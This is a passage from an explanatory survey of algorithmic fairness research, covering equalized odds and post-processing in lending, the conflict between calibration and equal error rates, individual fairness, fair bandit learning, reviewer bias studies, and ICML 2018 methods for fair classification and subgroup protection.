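|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
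| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates, with randomisation | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity reduces the lender's profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. Equalized odds reduces profit by nearly three times as much as equality of opportunity, because the lender can no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers. Equalized odds also makes loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would repay.

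The race-blind rule cost the lender almost nothing, but it made Black people who would not default much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. The scores were most accurate for white borrowers and less accurate even for Asian borrowers, who qualified at high rates.

These figures illustrate the criteria and don't predict what a real lender would earn. They count a person as defaulting if that person had trouble on any account. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, but only about 2% would default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues chose the broad definition because it brings out the difference between their two criteria. Liu and colleagues later built a model of lending on the same scores.

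### Biased labels and indistinguishable scenarios

Both criteria measure errors against the recorded labels, even when those labels are wrong. Suppose 60 out of 100 people in group b repaid, but the lender logged some payments late and recorded ten of these people as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records exactly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds but rejects ten of the 60 people who repaid. Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that labels may be unreliable or biased, and wrote that choosing them requires knowledge of the field.

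Even with correct labels, the criteria can't show why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues called a criterion *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the score or decision. Equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration are all oblivious. Hardt and colleagues also constructed two situations that no oblivious criterion can distinguish. In both, the group A and the outcome Y take the values 1 and −1.

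In Scenario I, the bank knows each applicant's group, perhaps through the language they speak at home, and has a record of their financial activity, X₂. The record is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score is R = A + X₂, which gives

P(Y = 1 given A, X₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(A + X₂))).

Two people with the same record, X₂ = 0.5, then get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, or repayment chances of 95% and 27%. The bank is using group membership against one of them. A fair-minded lender would presumably use a score based on X₂ alone, which satisfies equalized odds.

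In Scenario II, group membership affects a person's wealth, X₃, and repayment depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is simply R = X₃, with

P(Y = 1 given X₃) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X₃)).

This score looks much less objectionable, but it violates equalized odds. Correcting it means using X₃ − A, so people in the wealthier group need more wealth to get the same score. Hardt and colleagues described this as a kind of affirmative action.

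The two formulas have the same form, and X₃ has the same distribution within each group as A + X₂ has in Scenario I, so the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is the same in both scenarios. Any oblivious test must therefore flag the score in both or in neither, although the score looks like profiling by group in one scenario and like a judgement about wealth in the other.

Seeing the features would not by itself show which explanation is right. X₁ is the feature that reveals the group, and X₃ = X₁ + X₂ would fit the data equally well under both explanations. Choosing between them requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what. Counterfactual fairness makes this kind of assumption explicit. The version in the NIPS proceedings omits this result and refers readers to the longer manuscript. Hardt and colleagues concluded there that meeting their criteria does not prove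 a model fair, nor does violating them prove it unfair. They recommended using the criteria to find problems that need a closer look.

### Coin tosses and separate thresholds

Randomisation means that two people with identical applications can get different answers. In the first worked example, it cancels about a quarter of group 1's approvals at random. That would be hard to explain to an applicant, or to a court if the decision were about bail.

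The randomness also makes results harder to reproduce. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested the version of the method in Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit. Results differed between otherwise identical runs until Narla fixed the random seed in all 22 places where the code made predictions.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) notes that some uses require a deterministic classifier, even if it is less accurate or slightly violates the fairness constraint. Tolerating a small difference between the groups' rates may make randomisation unnecessary. In an example from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), a tolerance of five percentage points was enough.

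The bank also has to know each applicant's group when it decides. According to *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025), this requirement greatly limits how useful such methods are in practice. Applying a different threshold to each race also creates a legal problem, because the lender is treating applicants differently because of their race, which disparate-treatment law is meant to prevent.

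### When post-processing is far from optimal

The proof that the method is optimal depends on a very good score. Within months, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) how badly the method can perform without one. Srebro co-authored both papers.

One example in "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" has two groups and a yes-or-no feature X. Half of all people repay. Suppose that group membership A matches the outcome for 90% of people, that X matches it for 80%, and that X and A are independent once the outcome is known.

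1. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier follows A and ignores X. It is wrong for 10% of people, and it approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other.
2. Within each group the outputs are all the same, so post-processing has nothing with which to separate repayers from defaulters. Each group's region is the diagonal line, and the adjusted classifier is wrong half the time.
3. A classifier that follows X satisfies equalized odds and is wrong for only 20% of people.

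The gap is larger when the features are more informative. If A agrees with the outcome for 99% of people and X for 98%, a fair classifier with a 2% error rate exists, but post-processing still gives an error rate of 50%.

This doesn't contradict the optimality proof, because the proof starts from a score. In the first version of the example, the true probabilities of repayment in one group are 0.97 for people with X = 1 and 0.69 for everyone else. In the other group, they are 0.31 and 0.03. Thresholds of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would approve exactly the people with X = 1. The classifier's output didn't preserve these differences within each group, so post-processing couldn't use them.

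Post-processing a score can also fail if the model is too simple. Woodworth and colleagues considered a linear model that can use only one feature. Training selects A, and post-processing again can do no better than a constant prediction, which has a mean squared error of 0.25. A model using X would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 0.16. Because any model that learns from limited data has to be restricted in some way, they concluded that fairness has to be part of training. Their procedure trains a model under an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then post-processes it with the other half. They also proved that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier is computationally intractable in general, and proposed a weaker version of equalized odds that makes training practical for linear models.

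Woodworth and colleagues pointed out another gap. Hardt and colleagues had assumed that the joint distribution was known, but a finite sample can never confirm that two groups' error rates are exactly equal. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up a tenth of the population, the guarantee in the 2017 paper requires about 103,000 people to distinguish a perfectly equal classifier from one with a ten-point gap with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case bound, and a real test might need far fewer people, but small groups clearly make equality hard to check.

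Many researchers assumed that more elaborate methods would outperform post-processing. Cruz and Hardt tested this assumption using 11,000 models and six datasets, five of them from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They combined four standard learning algorithms with five fairness methods that change either the data or the training.

Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons of post-processing with other methods had two flaws. The other methods often started from a more accurate model, and they often met the fairness criterion only approximately, while post-processing had to meet it exactly. To correct for the first flaw, Cruz and Hardt "unprocessed" each model by choosing new thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying score was. To correct for the second, they wrote a linear programme that lets the groups' rates differ by a chosen amount.

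After these corrections, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method in the comparison, at every level of remaining inequality. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, so some of those methods helped by producing better scores.

Hardt was testing his own method, but the study was large and its code is public. Cruz and Hardt suggested that modern algorithms produce nearly ideal scores on tabular data, as the 2016 proof requires. They didn't test images or text. The 2017 counterexamples are correct. They seem to matter little for a lender that has a good score and keeps it, but they matter more for one that receives only yes-or-no decisions from a supplier.

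### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the method routinely. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard tool for equalising error rates, often as a first step before other goals, and uses it that way itself.

The main recent criticism is that equalized odds can reduce accuracy for the worst-off group as well as for the population as a whole. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied equalized-odds thresholds to four census prediction tasks, using many data splits and random seeds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points for both the whole population and the worst-off combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives positive and negative cases equal weight, the losses were 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group.

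This is *levelling down*, in which the gap closes because some people do worse and nobody does better. Tomar attributed it to the geometry of the method, since no shared point can be better than what is achievable for the group with the worst predictions. When the thresholds narrowed a gap between races or sexes, accuracy stayed within one point of the unconstrained model's in only 1.7% of cases.

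Tomar's result is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's. Cruz and Hardt compared post-processing with other ways of equalising error rates, while Tomar compared it with leaving the error rates unequal. Post-processing may well lose less accuracy than any other way of reaching equalized odds on such data and still lose a lot.

One response is to require that a fairness method not raise any group's error, as *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) does. The worked example would fail this requirement because group 1's error rate rises from 20% to 30%.

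The size of the initial disparity also seems to matter. Narla ran Fairlearn's tool on eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. It reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases where the groups' approval rates had differed by more than 20 points, and increased it in 3 of 4 cases where they had differed by less than 5. The numbers are small, and two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. In each of the five high-disparity cases where the tool had failed, the result reversed after Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on data the model had not been trained on, so some of the failures came from measurement and fitting.

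The method has done better where the training data are poor. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared fairness methods on models trained with artificial records, generated with added noise to protect real people's privacy. Post-processing reduced group disparities the most, and the equalized-odds version stayed stable as the level of privacy changed. Hardt and colleagues noted in 2016 that their method needs only aggregate statistics, so it could work without exposing anyone's data.

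Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, extended the geometry to several criteria at once. They choose a point in each group's region and allow the points to differ slightly, so that demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision (the same repayment rate among approved people in each group) all hold approximately. They then mix thresholds within each group so that as few of the original decisions as possible change. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and on census income data, their classifiers approximately met all three criteria with few changed decisions and close to the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

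## What did theoretical computer scientists bring to fairness research?

Theoretical computer scientists gave fairness research its best-known definition of individual fairness and proved that some appealing criteria for group fairness cannot all be met at once. Their reputations also gave the young field credibility, although it is hard to show that this helped any paper get into a main track.

### Similar people, similar chances

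Five years before *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Moritz Hardt and four other researchers proposed a definition of fairness that compares people rather than groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) required a decision rule to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Its running example came from a newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups. Capital One used the groups to choose which credit card to show each visitor.

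The definition needs a *similarity metric* d(x, y), a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how different two people x and y are for a particular task. The decision rule M gives each person a probability for every possible decision. It is fair if, for every two people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast an output can change as the input changes.

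An ordinary threshold breaks the condition. If a bank approves everyone with a score of at least 620, an applicant at 619 has no chance of approval and one at 620 is certain of it, though they are almost identical. Under the condition, the chance has to rise gradually with the score, so the bank must decide some cases by a weighted coin toss. The bank chooses the probabilities that minimise its expected loss while satisfying the condition for every pair of people, which is again a linear programme. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies the condition.

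The idea comes from *differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and others developed in the mid-2000s to protect people whose records are in a database. It requires that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a small number. Dwork and colleagues replaced databases with people and answers with decisions. If D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between probabilities, and d is ε times the number of records in which two databases differ, the fairness condition is exactly differential privacy.

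In "Fairness Through Awareness", "awareness" means knowing which group a person belongs to. Suppose one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and another steers them towards finance. An employer who hires finance students from both groups at the same rate achieves demographic parity but picks the weaker students from the first group. The employer has to know which group each student belongs to in order to recognize that an engineering student from the first resembles a finance student from the second. Parity for a whole group also doesn't guarantee parity for its subsets, a problem that multicalibration and related methods tried to address in 2018.

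Treating similar people alike leads to similar approval rates only if the groups themselves are similar. Dwork and colleagues measured how much two groups differ with the *earthmover distance*, the smallest average distance that members of one group must be moved to make it match the other. They proved that this distance equals the largest gap in approval rates possible when similar people are treated alike. At a distance of 0.3, a fair rule can approve one group up to 30 percentage points more often. For cases where society wants parity anyway, they proposed matching each member of the disadvantaged group with counterparts in the other group, at the lowest total distance, and giving that person the counterparts' chances of approval. Similar people within each group are still treated similarly.

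All of this depends on the metric, and nobody has found a general way to get one. Dwork and colleagues said that justifying the metric's availability was one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They imagined that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and the public could then argue about it. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork considered this a much harder problem than privacy: "I don't think humans can agree on who should be treated similarly to whom."

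Later work tried to avoid requiring a complete measure of similarity between individuals. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) describes a proposal to let a human arbiter judge similarity, but the arbiter must still decide what counts as similar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that a sample of the distances cannot guarantee the original condition and proposes a weaker one. The definition has therefore been more useful for showing what group criteria miss than for guiding a bank's decisions.

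### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In the autumn of 2016, two papers showed that the group criteria also had a problem. Both concerned *calibration*, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If a calibrated score gives people a 70% chance of repaying a loan, 70% of those people in each group repay it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, compared calibration with two other conditions: people who turn out positive should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who turn out negative. These two conditions extend equalized odds from yes-or-no decisions to scores. The proof that the three conditions conflict needs only a little algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its positive cases and x the average score of its negative cases.

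1. Scores match outcomes at every level under calibration, so the group's average score must be p.
2. The average score is also a weighted average of x and y, which gives (1 − p)x + py = p.
3. Rearranging gives (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).
4. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Unless both sides of the equation are zero, x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p), so the groups must also have the same p.
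5. Both sides are zero only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

In the earlier loan example, group a had a base rate of 80% and group b had a base rate of 50%. If a calibrated score gives repayers an average of 0.9 in both groups, defaulters must average 0.4 in group a and 0.1 in group b. No algorithm can remove this difference unless it predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

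In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reached a similar result for yes-or-no predictions of reoffending. A positive label here means that a person reoffends, so a false positive harms someone who would not have reoffended. She used the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of positive predictions that are right, instead of calibration. Equal PPV differs slightly from calibration, since a calibrated score can have a higher PPV in a group with more people far above the threshold.

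Her identity follows from counting people. In a group of n people, np reoffend, and the tool correctly labels np × TPR of them high risk. If a share PPV of all high-risk labels is right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every right one. Dividing the number of wrong labels by the n(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With both values at 0.7 and 100 people in each group, the numbers are:

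| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 35 | 21 |
| Others labelled high risk | 15 | 9 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Chouldechova then considered what this means for sentencing under a simple policy that gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. If the minimum is one year and the maximum is two, people who would not reoffend serve about two months longer on average in the first group than in the second.

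In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the identity, if PPV and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Both sides in the public dispute over COMPAS could therefore be right about their own criterion.

The proofs don't determine which criterion to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that without calibration, a judge would have an incentive to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. But calibration is a weak safeguard. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that models often satisfy it without any intervention, and that a designer can manipulate a score while keeping it calibrated. For example, a lender could ignore incomes and score everyone in a district by the district's average repayment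 rate. The score would be calibrated, but the lender could use it to deny loans to everyone in poorer districts, including people who would repay.

### How much can be saved if calibration is kept?

Kleinberg and Raghavan continued this work with colleagues at Cornell and brought it to the main track of NIPS in 2017. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) asked how far they would have to relax equalized odds to keep calibration.

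They measured errors by average scores, so x is the false positive rate and 1 − y is the false negative rate. Step 3 of the proof shows that, for any calibrated score, the two rates rise and fall together in a proportion set by the base rate. The groups can share one of these rates, or one weighted sum of the two, but sharing a second rate or weighted sum again requires perfect prediction.

If nobody can improve the scores, the group with better predictions has to get worse ones. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of a randomly chosen share of that group with the group's base rate. Suppose repayers average 0.9 in group a and 0.85 in group b, with base rates of 80% and 50% as before. The bank can close this gap by giving half of group a's applicants, chosen at random, a score of 0.8. Repayers in both groups then average 0.85. But the average score of defaulters rises from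 0.4 to 0.6 in group a and stays at 0.15 in group b, so the gap between defaulters grows from 25 to 45 points.

Sometimes even this is impossible. If repayers in group b averaged only 0.7, the bank could not lower the average for repayers in group a to match, because they would still average 0.8 if the bank ignored everything about them except their group.

Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets. In predicting income, they could equalise false negative rates between men and women, but the gap in false positive rates widened. In predicting heart disease for middle-aged and older adults, the method added little error because the two groups' weighted errors were already almost equal. With COMPAS, matching the false positive rates would have required making white defendants' scores worse than giving everyone the base rate.

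In "On Fairness and Calibration" (2017), Geoff Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method could equalise the chosen cost across groups with fewer errors than theirs, which withholds information about a random selection of people. They still found this solution hard to accept, because few doctors or judges would want a system to do that. They concluded that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates, and that for COMPAS the most useful change would be better predictions for Black defendants.

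### Fairness while an algorithm is still learning

Both lines of work start from known probabilities or a finished score. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), one of the few fairness papers at NIPS 2016, considers a lender that has to learn who repays by making loans. It models this as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. In each round, the learner chooses one of k options, called arms, and sees the reward only for that choice. An arm could represent a category of loan applicants, with repayment as the reward.

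A learner is fair in their sense if, with high probability, it never gives one arm a better chance than another unless the first has a higher expected reward. This is hard to achieve because the learner does not know the rewards at the start, and an ordinary algorithm makes guesses that may favour a worse applicant. The reinforcement-learning paper at ICML 2017 later applied the same rule to long-term rewards.

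Their algorithm keeps a *confidence interval* for each arm, a range that very probably contains its true average reward. Suppose the intervals for three arms are 0.60 to 0.80, 0.50 to 0.65 and 0.30 to 0.55. The first arm is clearly better than the third, but the second might equal either one, so the algorithm has to give all three the same chance of being chosen. It drops an arm only when a gap separates that arm's interval from the chain of overlapping intervals that includes the leader's.

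This caution slows learning. An ordinary algorithm starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while a fair one needs about k³. Joseph and colleagues proved that no fair algorithm can avoid this. In the hard cases, neighbouring arms differ by about 1/k in average reward, and detecting this takes about k² observations of an arm. Until then, the learner has to spread its choices evenly over k arms, so it needs about k³ rounds in total. With ten times as many arms, an ordinary algorithm needs about ten times as many rounds, and a fair one about 1,000 times as many.

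They extended the analysis to applicants with individual features. In this setting, fair learning is about as hard as learning in which an algorithm must either predict accurately or decline to predict. It is manageable if repayment depends on a weighted sum of features. If repayment requires that several unknown conditions all hold, such as having a degree and a clean driving record, the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the number of features.

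Unlike Dwork and colleagues, they did not need an outside authority to supply a metric, because they used expected reward instead. Fairness therefore depends on what the lender counts as a reward, so biased records distort this criterion just as they distort equalized odds. The definition also permits a long period in which good and bad applicants have equal chances. During that period, it keeps the lender from favoring worse applicants over better ones but doesn't get good applicants more loans.

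### Who the theorists were and where they published

Dwork was already a leading figure in cryptography and privacy. Kleinberg had won the Nevanlinna Prize, then the main international award for theoretical computer science, in 2006, and Michael Kearns had co-written a standard textbook on the theory of machine learning. Sendhil Mullainathan was an economist at Harvard, and Alexandra Chouldechova a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, so the impossibility results also came from outside computer science. Boston Global Forum's *Cynthia Dwork* (2026) lists a National Medal of Science from 2024 and a Japan Prize from 2026, but these came too late to affect her standing in 2016.

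Much of this work first appeared outside the main tracks. "Fairness Through Awareness" and the paper by Kleinberg and colleagues appeared at Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, a smaller conference, and Chouldechova published in the journal *Big Data*. The ideas reached NIPS and ICML partly through the same people. Richard Zemel, a co-author of "Fairness Through Awareness", addressed how to compare people in his 2013 ICML paper. Hardt co-organised the 2014 workshop and then wrote the equality-of-opportunity paper.

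Dwork told Quanta Magazine that after her work on privacy she had wanted a new problem with social implications, and could see that fairness would be "a major concern in real life". She and her co-authors also said that a long conversation with the computer scientist Amos Fiat started the project. According to Harvard's *Cynthia Dwork a brief intellectual biography*, she "launched the theoretical investigation of algorithmic fairness" in 2012. Harvard is her own university, though, and data-mining researchers had been working on discrimination since 2008. None of these sources covers whether her reputation, or anyone else's, made reviewers at NIPS or ICML more receptive.

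### Do famous names sway reviewers?

Experiments suggest that famous names help a paper when reviewers can see them. For *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had four people review each paper submitted to a conference on web search and data mining, and showed the authors' names to only two of them. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from top universities and by 2.10 for papers from top companies. Multiplying the odds by 1.63 would raise a 25% chance of a positive review to about 35%.

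Tomkins and colleagues also describe an experiment at an orthopaedics journal, which sent 256 reviewers an invented paper attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons but showed the names to only some of them. Among the 119 who replied, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable. But in an earlier experiment with 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, hiding names made no significant difference for authors at the top institutions. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a more recent field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who saw names favoured senior co-authors, but blinded and unblinded review agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, partly because of noise.

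NIPS and ICML hid authors' names from reviewers, so these results do not apply to them directly. But both conferences allowed authors to post preprints under their names. In *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (2022), Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at a conference on economics and computation. More than a third of respondents admitted searching online for a paper they had to review.

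Studies of whether this changes decisions use data from ICLR, another machine learning conference, which also publishes its rejections. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) compared papers with similar review scores and found that a visible preprint helped papers from Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell, with no significant gain for other universities. But better papers may also be more likely to be posted early. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (2023), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching similar papers and using later citations as a rough check on quality. An apparent advantage of about ten percentage points shrank to less than four points in seven of their nine analyses, and they found no significant difference between well-known and lesser-known authors. Their correction assumes that posting early does not itself bring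 more citations, which they could not test.

The preprint dates suggest that this effect was limited for the NIPS papers. Joseph and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2016, before the reviews, so a reviewer could have found their names. The equality-of-opportunity preprint appeared in October 2016, after the decisions, and the preprint by Pleiss and colleagues appeared in September 2017, around the time the conference announced its decisions. A reviewer might still have guessed an author from the topic or a workshop talk.

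It is therefore only an inference that the theorists' reputations raised the subject's standing. Their reputations probably mattered more where names were visible, such as when organizers chose speakers for tutorials and workshops, or when students decided what to work on. The form of the work may also have helped, an inference that fits anonymous review better. A reviewer with no interest in discrimination law could still check a proof that fair learning needs k³ rounds, and judge it like any other result in learning theory.

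## How did papers at ICML 2018 train fair classifiers and protect smaller subgroups?

Two papers at ICML 2018 trained classifiers under fairness constraints, one for a few groups and the other for a huge number of overlapping subgroups. A third corrected a model's scores for a similarly large number of subgroups. All three broke the problem into a series of ordinary learning tasks that existing software could handle. In later tests on census and credit data, simpler methods often did about as well.

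### Putting a price on unfairness

Post-processing adjusts a finished model, and Woodworth and colleagues had shown in 2017 how badly this can work when the model's output has lost information that a fair rule needs. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) changed the training instead. A *reduction* solves one problem by turning it into another that already has a solution. The paper's method turns fair classification into ordinary classification on reweighted examples, so it works with almost any training algorithm.

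They start by writing the fairness criterion as a list of inequalities. For demographic parity, let μₐ be the approval rate in group a and μ the rate for everyone. The bank then needs

μₐ − μ ≤ ε and μ − μₐ ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance, and the same two inequalities for group b. Equalized odds takes the same form, with separate rates for repayers and defaulters. Calibration does not fit, because it concerns the people who receive a particular score, and training changes who those people are.

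The method looks for a randomised classifier Q, which draws one classifier h from a collection with probability Q(h) and uses it to decide. Q's error rate and approval rates are weighted averages of those of the classifiers in the collection, so the problem is linear in Q. Randomising also allows better combinations of accuracy and fairness than a single classifier does.

Next, each inequality k gets a price λₖ of zero or more. The *Lagrangian* adds the priced violations to the error:

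L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ × (amount by which Q violates inequality k).

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One chooses Q to make L small, and the other chooses the prices to make L large, with a cap B on their sum. The game runs in rounds:

1. Every inequality has a running total θₖ, which starts at zero. Its price is λₖ = B × e^θₖ / (1 + Σⱼ e^θⱼ).
2. The classifier player trains an ordinary classifier on examples whose weights reflect the current prices.
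3. The price player adds a multiple of each inequality's violation to its running total. Because the totals enter the price as exponents, the price of an inequality that stays violated climbs quickly. This update is the *exponentiated gradient* method.
4. The game stops when neither player's average choice could improve by more than a small amount ν. The final classifier picks one of the rounds at random and uses the classifier from that round.

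The averaging matters because the classifier from one round may favour group a and the classifier from the next may favour group b. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire proved in 1996 that the players' average choices in such a game approach an equilibrium.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and the bank has been approving too many people in group a. Suppose also that the prices add 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone in group a and subtract 0.2 for anyone in group b. An ordinary mistake costs 1. The weight of each example is the difference between the two costs:

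| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Better decision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, repays | 0.2 | 1 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Group a, defaults | 1.2 | 0 | Refuse | 1.2 |
| Group b, repays | −0.2 | 1 | Approve | 1.2 |
| Group b, defaults | 0.8 | 0 | Refuse | 0.8 |

The training software takes only examples with labels and weights, so it doesn't have to account for fairness. If the penalty for approving someone in group a rises above 1, it exceeds the penalty for refusing a repayer, so the algorithm trains on repayers in that group as if they had defaulted. This resembles the label changes that Kamiran and Calders made in 2009, except that the penalties determine the extent of the changes.

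### What the method guarantees

Let Q* be the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the constraints, drawn from the same family of models. For most families, with n training examples and n_g examples in the smallest group a constraint concerns, the result Q̂ satisfies with high probability

err(Q̂) ≤ err(Q*) + 2ν + (a term that shrinks like 1/√n),

violation of each inequality ≤ (1 + 2ν)/B + (a term that shrinks like 1/√n_g).

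The classifier is almost fair and almost as accurate as the best fair one, but the fairness guarantee is weaker for groups with little data. The result also assumes that the training algorithm finds the best classifier for any set of weights, which real algorithms don't always do.

The worst-case bounds are loose. With B = 10 and ν = 0.01, the optimisation alone could leave a violation of about ten percentage points, and the bound for demographic parity with two groups allows up to 26 million rounds. Actual runs are much shorter. In Cruz and Hardt's large comparison, the method took about ten times as long as training one ordinary model.

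A bank using this method needs to know people's groups during training but not when it decides on a loan, unless group membership is one of the features. Post-processing needs it at both stages. But the method still produces a set of classifiers and chooses among them at random. Where this is unacceptable, Agarwal and colleagues proposed trying a grid of penalty weights and keeping the single best classifier. This requires searching over only one number for demographic parity with two groups, but six for equalized odds with four groups, which they considered too much computation.

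### Results and the Fairlearn library

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: incomes of American adults (48,842 people), reoffending in COMPAS (7,918), bar exam results of law students (20,649) and occupations in the Dutch census (60,420). They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

The method matched or beat post-processing and two older ways of changing the training data, within statistical uncertainty. Most approaches could remove much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the loss was largest on the Dutch data. Post-processing brought the disparity to about zero but sometimes made more errors than the new method at a similar level of disparity. Reweighting the data once, without the game, often left a substantial disparity.

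In Cruz and Hardt's less favourable 2023 comparison, exponentiated gradient was among the best of the methods that alter data or training, but post-processing did at least as well.

The method nevertheless became widely available after Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, which grew into a general toolkit for measuring and improving fairness. Two of them, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, co-wrote Microsoft's 2020 report on the toolkit, which *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) cites. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that changing a model's output labels was the most common way for GitHub projects to reduce bias until 2021, when fairness constraints, which Agarwal and colleagues had used, became more common.

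Researchers still build on the method and compare new methods with it. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two classes, and *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses Fairlearn's version and the 2016 post-processing method as baselines.

### Fair by race and by sex, unfair in combination

The reductions method protects the groups that someone lists. A bank that lists men, women, group a and group b could end up with these approvals per 100 applicants:

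| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Group b | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A classifier can approve men and women at the same rate, and members of two other groups at the same rate, but still give a woman in one of those groups less than half the chance of a man in the same group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They posted their paper, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, in November 2017 and presented it at ICML the next summer.

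The bank could simply list all four cells. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, though, there are more than a million cells, and many of them contain few people or none. Nor can anyone demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because one such subgroup consists of exactly the people the classifier gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore chose a middle course. They protect every subgroup that a simple rule on the protected attributes can define, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum above a threshold. For each such subgroup g, they require

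(share of people in g) × |approval rate in g − overall approval rate| ≤ γ.

Each cell in the table contains a quarter of the applicants and differs from the overall rate by 20 points, so the formula gives 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The formula for false positive rates is the same, except that the share counts only members of g with a negative label.

Multiplying by the subgroup's share keeps chance variation in tiny subgroups from dominating, but it also protects small minorities less. If γ is 0.005, the approval rate of a subgroup with 10% of the applicants can differ from the overall rate by up to 5 percentage points, and that of a subgroup with 1% by up to 50.

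### Why checking is as hard as learning

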